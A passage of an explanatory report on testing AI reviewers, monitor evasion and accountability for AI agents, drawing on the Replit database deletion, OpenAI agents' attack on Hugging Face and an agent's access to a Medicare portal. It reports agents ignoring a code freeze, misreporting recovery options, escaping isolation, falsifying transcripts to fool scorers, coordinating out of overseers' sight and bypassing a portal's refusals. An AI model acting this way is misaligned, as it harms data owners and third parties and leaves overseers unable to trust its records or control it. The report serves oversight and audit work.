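Testing the same violations repeatedly does not solve this. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested code review with eight planted defects and three runs for each. Two versions of the system with identical first-round instructions found 15 and 20 of a possible 24 in that round. Each version usually found a given defect in all three runs or missed it in all three, so the repeats added little information. Two improvements that looked statistically significant no longer did when Kwon treated the eight defects, rather than the 24 attempts, as the sample. Testing a hundred different violations is therefore much more informative than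 testing ten violations ten times each.

If the same model also writes the planted violations, it will tend to write ones that it recognises, and the reviewer will look better than it is. People can write some from past incidents. The most useful cases are mistakes that the coder made and that hidden tests or customers later revealed. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the violations that people planted but only 45 percent of the coder's own undetected mistakes, the company has direct evidence of correlated errors.

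The test also has to present the change the way the reviewer normally receives it. Khullar and colleagues found that models often judged ready-made examples well but were too lenient with their own actions. If the company has the coder review its work in the same conversation, testing with violations pasted in from elsewhere will make those reviews look more reliable than they are.

### When a model evades a rule on purpose

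Deliberate evasion undermines these measurements. A 10 percent miss rate is an average over the violations in the test. A coder that could predict which violations the reviewer misses could commit only those, and nearly all of them would pass. The coder may be better at predicting them if both agents run on the same model. A model that can recognise a test could also behave well only during the test.

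The coder also writes much of the evidence about its own conduct, including its reports and visible reasoning. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Baker and colleagues on monitors that read a model's reasoning. If the monitor reads only text that the model produces, training can teach the model to evade it. A second model that reads the same text has the same weakness, even if it comes from another developer.

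To limit what an evasive coder can do, the company needs controls that don't depend on what the coder reports, such as the finance manager's direct approval and the refund service's own record of the limit. These controls work whatever the coder intends, but only for the routes the company has covered. If the rules omit customer exceptions, an evasive coder can deliberately use the same gap that an ordinary coder might use by accident.

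Two agents running on the same model may approve each other's unsafe work without colluding. Khullar and colleagues found that leniency can produce this pattern in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. An investigator who finds a series of lenient reviews should therefore check how the company presented the changes to the reviewer before concluding that the agents colluded.

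## What the records showed in real incidents

Three incidents in 2025 and 2026 show how well rules and records worked when agents affected real systems. A coding agent sold by the company Replit deleted a customer's database. OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. In each case, people later worked out at least roughly what had happened, but this took anywhere from almost no time to nearly two months.

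### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing blocked the agent from writing to the database.

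Lemkin noticed quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. The agent told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data, but he tried it anyway and it worked. If he had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up data that Replit still had.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database, but this generated explanation doesn't establish what caused the deletion. The public account rests mostly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which are better evidence of what the agent wrote than of why it acted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem and said that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy cannot delete live data, even if it misreads or ignores an instruction to stop.

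### The rules in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

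The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Software was also meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet, but they shared a store of software packages and found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

Nothing enforced the instruction about the intended weakness. Within hours of finding the board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so an agent could have passed by submitting it. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would look through their transcripts for cheating. They spent the following days trying to evade a check that did not exist, partly by learning to falsify their own transcripts. The warning had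 given them a reason to tamper with records.

Many of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the harness and system prompt it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise other systems could fall to less than one percent of its earlier level. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the experiments don't show how much the written instructions contributed.

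### Warnings before the attack

Staff and monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the evaluation and its improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
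| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new work and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because the monitoring worked, and the people who read the result identified the message board. Yet OpenAI reports that when it repaired the package store on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that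 the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, which still didn't know that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The two companies made the connection by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

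On 27 June, OpenAI's default when staff were unsure about an alert was to let the activity continue. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for.

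### What the transcripts and messages could prove

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated outside the board. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times.

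About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that had run. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests like this one, and setting them up left visible traces in the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications.

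OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log. Neither report establishes whether they do, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

The transcripts contained too much text for three people to read. Most were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. In its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

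In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. An analysis agent's summary of the episode did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the investigators asked to review the episode, suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that either analysis agent had lied, but could not rule it out. They said they were less confident in their findings than they would be about an incident simple enough for people to examine by hand.

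### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's report instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

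The sequence of events supports the investigators' reading, regardless of what the agents wrote about their aims. Agents on the board could already produce the expected answers about two days before the attack began, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. OpenAI's description better fits some of the earlier activity, including requests on 8 July for evaluation material stored at Hugging Face.

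The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One reason they gave for joining was that it would benefit other agents. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, although some may have done so only briefly. At least one agent declined because it judged the activity malicious.

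The investigators could only guess why the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning. In the cases they saw, the tampering was meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

### The agents' own controls

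Agents on the board developed many of the controls an organisation might use, such as assigning owners to shared files, announcing holds and allowing time for vetoes. When a file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put a backup in place. The owner later thanked the agent. In a riskier case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

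After one agent accidentally posted as another, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

These controls helped the agents avoid mistakes in work they had no permission to do. A signature could show which agent had approved a step against Hugging Face, but no agent on the board had the authority to approve such a step.

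### The terms of the outside investigation

The investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they examined. OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they saw were from 7 July or later. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

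More access changed what the investigators understood. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, during which they worked with about 285 selected transcripts. It invited them back twice and eventually added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a term that appeared all over the board, for a phase of a project. They learned only on the last visit that it was part of an agent's name.

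OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they were worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

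A commenter on the forum copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has also asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

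The investigators did not assess OpenAI's own conduct, including its safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies, and this was the most important limit for accountability. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

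The press accounts don't include the agent's instructions, so the only rule known to have been in force is the portal's refusal. Software enforced that rule, but not well enough. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

OpenAI's records were sufficient to reconstruct the visit, but it discovered the access only on 11 August, during a review of its models' behaviour begun after the Hugging Face attack. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security weaknesses. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate five days later.

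The Australian government had not itself detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The government may have caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later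 reported that emails and texts showed delays and worries in Canberra.

Several facts were still unclear when the government announced the breach. TechRadar reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but does not report what the files contained. Albanese named three other government sites that the agent might have affected. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with those sites seemed entirely normal and involved only public information.

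### From the event to its disclosure

The intervals below run from the start of each event.

| | Replit | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the event | July 2025 | 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| The agent's operator knew | Almost at once | 9 days | 54 days |
| The affected party knew | Almost at once | 2 days at most | 84 days |
| The public knew | Within days | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI | 98 days |

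Lemkin was both the operator and the affected party, and he could see that his data was gone. Hugging Face's own defences revealed the intrusion. The Medicare portal kept working and lost no data, so nothing obvious prompted anyone to look. Routine log reading matters most for detecting violations like this one, which may cause no damage that would prompt a search.

More logging alone would not have shortened the longest delays. OpenAI did not read its records of the Medicare visit for 54 days, and after reading them it took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. In the Hugging Face case, people investigated an alert two weeks before the attack and decided to let the run continue.

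The refund company could have the same problems even with a perfect log. If software flags a refund deployment that bypassed the gate, the company needs a named person who will see the alert that day and has the authority to stop the release agent. Before any incident, it should also set a rule that the agent stays off while that person is unsure, and choose who will tell any affected customers.

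## Who answers for an agent's actions: owners, auditors and law

Suppose the coder puts the exception for long-standing customers in a new file, which `check_R4` misses, and the release agent deploys it without asking anyone. Over the next month, the company pays $38,000 in refunds that a staff member should have reviewed first. The log correctly identifies the coder and the release agent, but neither can repay the money or answer to a regulator.

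Responsibility therefore has to end with a person or an organisation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. The guide recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the coder's identity leads only to the planner, another record has to link the planner to a person or department.

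### The parties behind the refund change

Four parties made decisions that bear on the unreviewed refunds, or might seem to have made them.

| Party | What it decided | What it has to explain | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule author | The wording of R4 and the list of refund files | Why a new file could change refunds without approval | The rule and the check |
| Finance manager | Nothing about the exception | Only the versions they approved | Future approvals |
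| The company | To let agents change and deploy refund code | Why this outcome was possible | Permissions, staffing, losses |
| Model developer | How to train and describe the model | Whether it disclosed known weaknesses | The model and its documentation |

The finance manager's approval, A-31, covered the $250 limit, and the gate never showed them the exception. They are still the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the approval. They would be much more accountable if the gate had shown them the exception and they had approved it without reading it.

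If a model drafted R4, the person who adopted the draft should answer for it, since R2 lets only humans change the rules. The model's developer couldn't have known about R4, but the company can still ask the developer whether it disclosed relevant weaknesses and announced changes to the model. IMDA advises companies to settle such obligations in their contracts with suppliers. If a supplier doesn't offer features such as separate agent identities and logs of tool calls, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

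The company answers to its customers for the whole result. Customers usually have no contract with the model developer and cannot know which employee wrote R4.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can divide responsibility internally. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the development team maintains the safeguards and watches for model changes, and staff must check each draft before using it. The refund company could copy this division, but its problem is harder because it starts paying out money as soon as an exception is deployed, whereas a person reads every PwC draft before anyone relies on it.

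### Owners in name only

Suppose the company's policy names the finance manager as the owner of the refund agents. This helps only if the manager can do an owner's job.

Without access to the logs, the manager can only repeat what the agents reported, so nobody can check that account against evidence. The manager also cannot correct anything without authority to suspend the release agent or change its permissions. The company could still penalise the manager, but the agents would go on working as before.

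A lack of time is harder to notice, because the manager formally has all the authority they need. If 60 requests arrive on a day full of meetings, the manager may approve them all without reading any, and the log may show only the 60 approvals.

In all these cases, the policy names an owner, which seems to meet the first condition of accountability, an identifiable party. But somebody else may have given the release agent its credentials or refused to pay for a second reviewer. Investigators who stop at the named owner will miss that person.

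*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It lists the evidence a company should have instead: a named reviewer, the reviewer's decision authority, the events that trigger an intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The refund company could test most of this in an afternoon by asking the manager to find the log of the last refund deployment and then suspend the release agent. If the manager needs an engineer for either task, the control depends on that engineer being available, and the policy should include this.

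### The guidance of six cyber agencies

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The guidance, which CISA wrote with five other agencies, treats accountability as one of five kinds of risk, alongside privileges, design, behaviour and the structure of multi-agent systems.

Some accountability risks limit what an investigator can find out afterwards. An agent may start further tasks or agents that its operators cannot see. It may also act differently when given the same prompt again, so rerunning the task may not reproduce the fault. Logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to find.

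The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use an invented procurement agent to illustrate a worse problem. To save effort, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log records these actions under the trusted agent's identity, so it looks legitimate, which delays detection.

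Even if every entry in such a log is unaltered and attributed to the right agent, an auditor who checks only the agent's name and permissions could miss an attack, because those checks don't show who caused the agent to act. In the refund example, an attacker who controlled the ticket system could submit a request in the operations manager's name, which would make entry 1 of the log false. R4 would still give some protection, because the gate needs an approval that comes directly from the finance manager.

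The agencies' recommendations on privileges would also limit the damage. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and only the privileges its task requires. They say systems should refuse any agent missing from a central register, check authorisation at every request rather than once at start-up, and issue short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

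The agencies recommend points where people can watch, interrupt, approve or reverse an agent's work. They also recommend keeping a unified log of exchanges between agents, readable entries for tool use and its results, and a log of changes to identities and privileges. Finally, they recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This recommendation needs more care than the agencies give it, because approvals from extra agents add little if all the agents run on one model and share its misreadings.

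The guidance is non-binding. It advises organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors, but leaves them to decide who should be responsible.

### Singapore and NIST on agent identity

IMDA's guide is more specific about people, with example duties for senior leaders, product teams, security teams and users. Under its identity rules, a company should record whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, if the operations manager is not allowed to deploy software, the planner should not gain that power by acting on the manager's behalf.

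The guide is voluntary. Singapore first published it as a best-practice guide on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The May 2026 version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

One company in it, the automation software seller Dayos, is stricter than the refund company. Its agent handles about 60 percent of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. These actions are all reversible, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30 percent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. Under Dayos's rules, the refund company would have no release agent, and a person would deploy the new limit.

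NIST is working on how to prove which agent acted and on whose behalf. In February 2026 it released a concept paper for a possible project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), and asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means having evidence good enough that a party cannot credibly deny its own action. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as "soliciting comments", so companies cannot yet follow it as a standard.

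NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on those comments, describes the most common way to lose track of who acted. People share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own user accounts, so the records attribute the agent's actions to the person. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it.

The problem is harder when the agent belongs to a customer. If a customer gives an agent their password and the agent asks for a refund, the company may be unable to tell whether the request came from the customer or the agent. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy to use.

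### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles matter most for records and oversight.

| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override or stop it |
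| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A company that builds its own agents on another firm's model can therefore be both provider and deployer, and cannot pass the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 19 to that firm just because it trained the model.

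Article 26 requires that the people who oversee the system have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which nearly rules out owners in name only.

Article 12 requires less than the refund company needs from its logs. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring. For most systems, it does not list the fields a log must contain, so a log might comply without naming the approver or the version of a rule.

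The six-month minimum is also too short for some investigations. It would have covered the 54 days OpenAI took to discover its agent's visit to the Medicare portal, but OpenAI later began to review tests going back almost a year, to November 2025. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not review tests that old.

Most everyday agents fall outside these four articles. High-risk systems belong to the fields in Annex III of the Act or to products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Annex III fields include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but a coding assistant or the refund company's four agents probably would not, although other laws on payments or personal data may still require records. The OpenAI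 agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were doing a cyber evaluation and research on public spending, respectively, and neither is an Annex III field.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products under EU safety law

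The deadline for Annex III systems was previously 2 August 2026, and sources that still give that date, including the IAPP article, are out of date. The legislators say they delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

The Act also exempts systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For agents, the exemption will often depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

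The amendment also names agentic AI in a new list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The list concerns which systems a body may assess and does not make every agent high-risk.

### What an auditor can test

When an auditor reports that a company's agents are under control, the reader needs to know which of the following questions the auditor answered.

| Question | What the auditor does at the refund company | What a good result leaves open |
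|---|---|---|
| Do the rules exist? | Reads R1 to R5, their earlier versions and the names of their owners | Whether anything enforces them |
| Did the controls operate over a period? | Matches six months of deployments with gate verdicts and approvals | Harm by a route that the controls do not cover |
| Were the outcomes acceptable? | Checks whether the refunds that needed review received it | Whether the company was lucky |

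The company that lost $38,000 might do well on the first two questions. Its rules were in order, and the gate ran before every deployment and applied the check correctly. Only someone who looked at the refunds would have found the problem. A company with no gate could go a year without a wrong refund and do well on the last question.

To test whether controls operated, an auditor needs a full list of the cases. The auditor should take this list of deployments directly from the refund service, because a company that chooses the sample can leave out awkward deployments.

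An auditor can learn little from rare events. Suppose only six deployments in six months changed the refund files, and the finance manager decided all six correctly. If the six are typical and independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the manager's error rate still runs from 0 to about 46 percent. Planting changes that the manager should refuse would give the auditor more evidence. The gate needs fewer repeated tests than the manager because it is a program, which normally gives the same answer to the same case.

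IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or a short response time may mean that people approve without thinking, but neither proves it. A longer response time doesn't prove care either. The log shows that the manager approved the $250 limit 12 minutes after it was referred, but the manager may have spent most of that time in a meeting. These figures mainly help an auditor decide which approvals to examine.

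Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, mainly shows that rules and processes exist and gives some evidence that they operate. The standard requires an AI management system, including a policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. A certifier examines documents, interviews staff and samples records to check that the organisation runs this system. The certificate does not show that any particular agent acted acceptably, and a company could hold one while R4 had a gap. It may also cover only part of the company, so a customer who relies on it should check its scope.

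Questions about outcomes are the hardest to audit because somebody first has to decide which outcomes are acceptable. If the refund company has never decided how many unreviewed refunds it can tolerate, the auditor can count them but can't say whether there are too many.

### Should the law require records?

The main argument for requiring companies to keep records is that a company that expects trouble has a reason not to. If logging is voluntary, the refund company could delete its logs each week to avoid an embarrassing finding, and a customer who lost money would have nothing to check the company's account against. A legal duty to keep logs would put the company at fault simply for not having them.

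The law can also supply the forum and the consequences that a company's own framework lacks. The amended Act lets the AI Office, the EU body that directly supervises some AI systems, demand information from the companies it supervises and inspect them. If a company refuses, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

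Critics of such duties object that documentation can replace control. Written policies and named owners take less work to put in place than a working gate, and are easier for an inspector to check. A company can then put its effort into records for the inspector while its agents keep permissions that nobody has reviewed. The procurement example adds to this concern, because a complete set of records made the misuse look normal.

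The burden also falls unevenly. In the same amendment, the EU weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because legislators found it a burden on smaller firms. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The objection applies most to duties that a company can meet by writing something down, and less to records that a control produces as it works. A regulator could ask the refund company for its gate's refusals over the past six months, the results of its planted changes, and the time its staff took to suspend an agent in the last drill. The company could forge these records, but an honest company can produce them only if it has a gate, tests it, and has given someone the power to switch the agent off.
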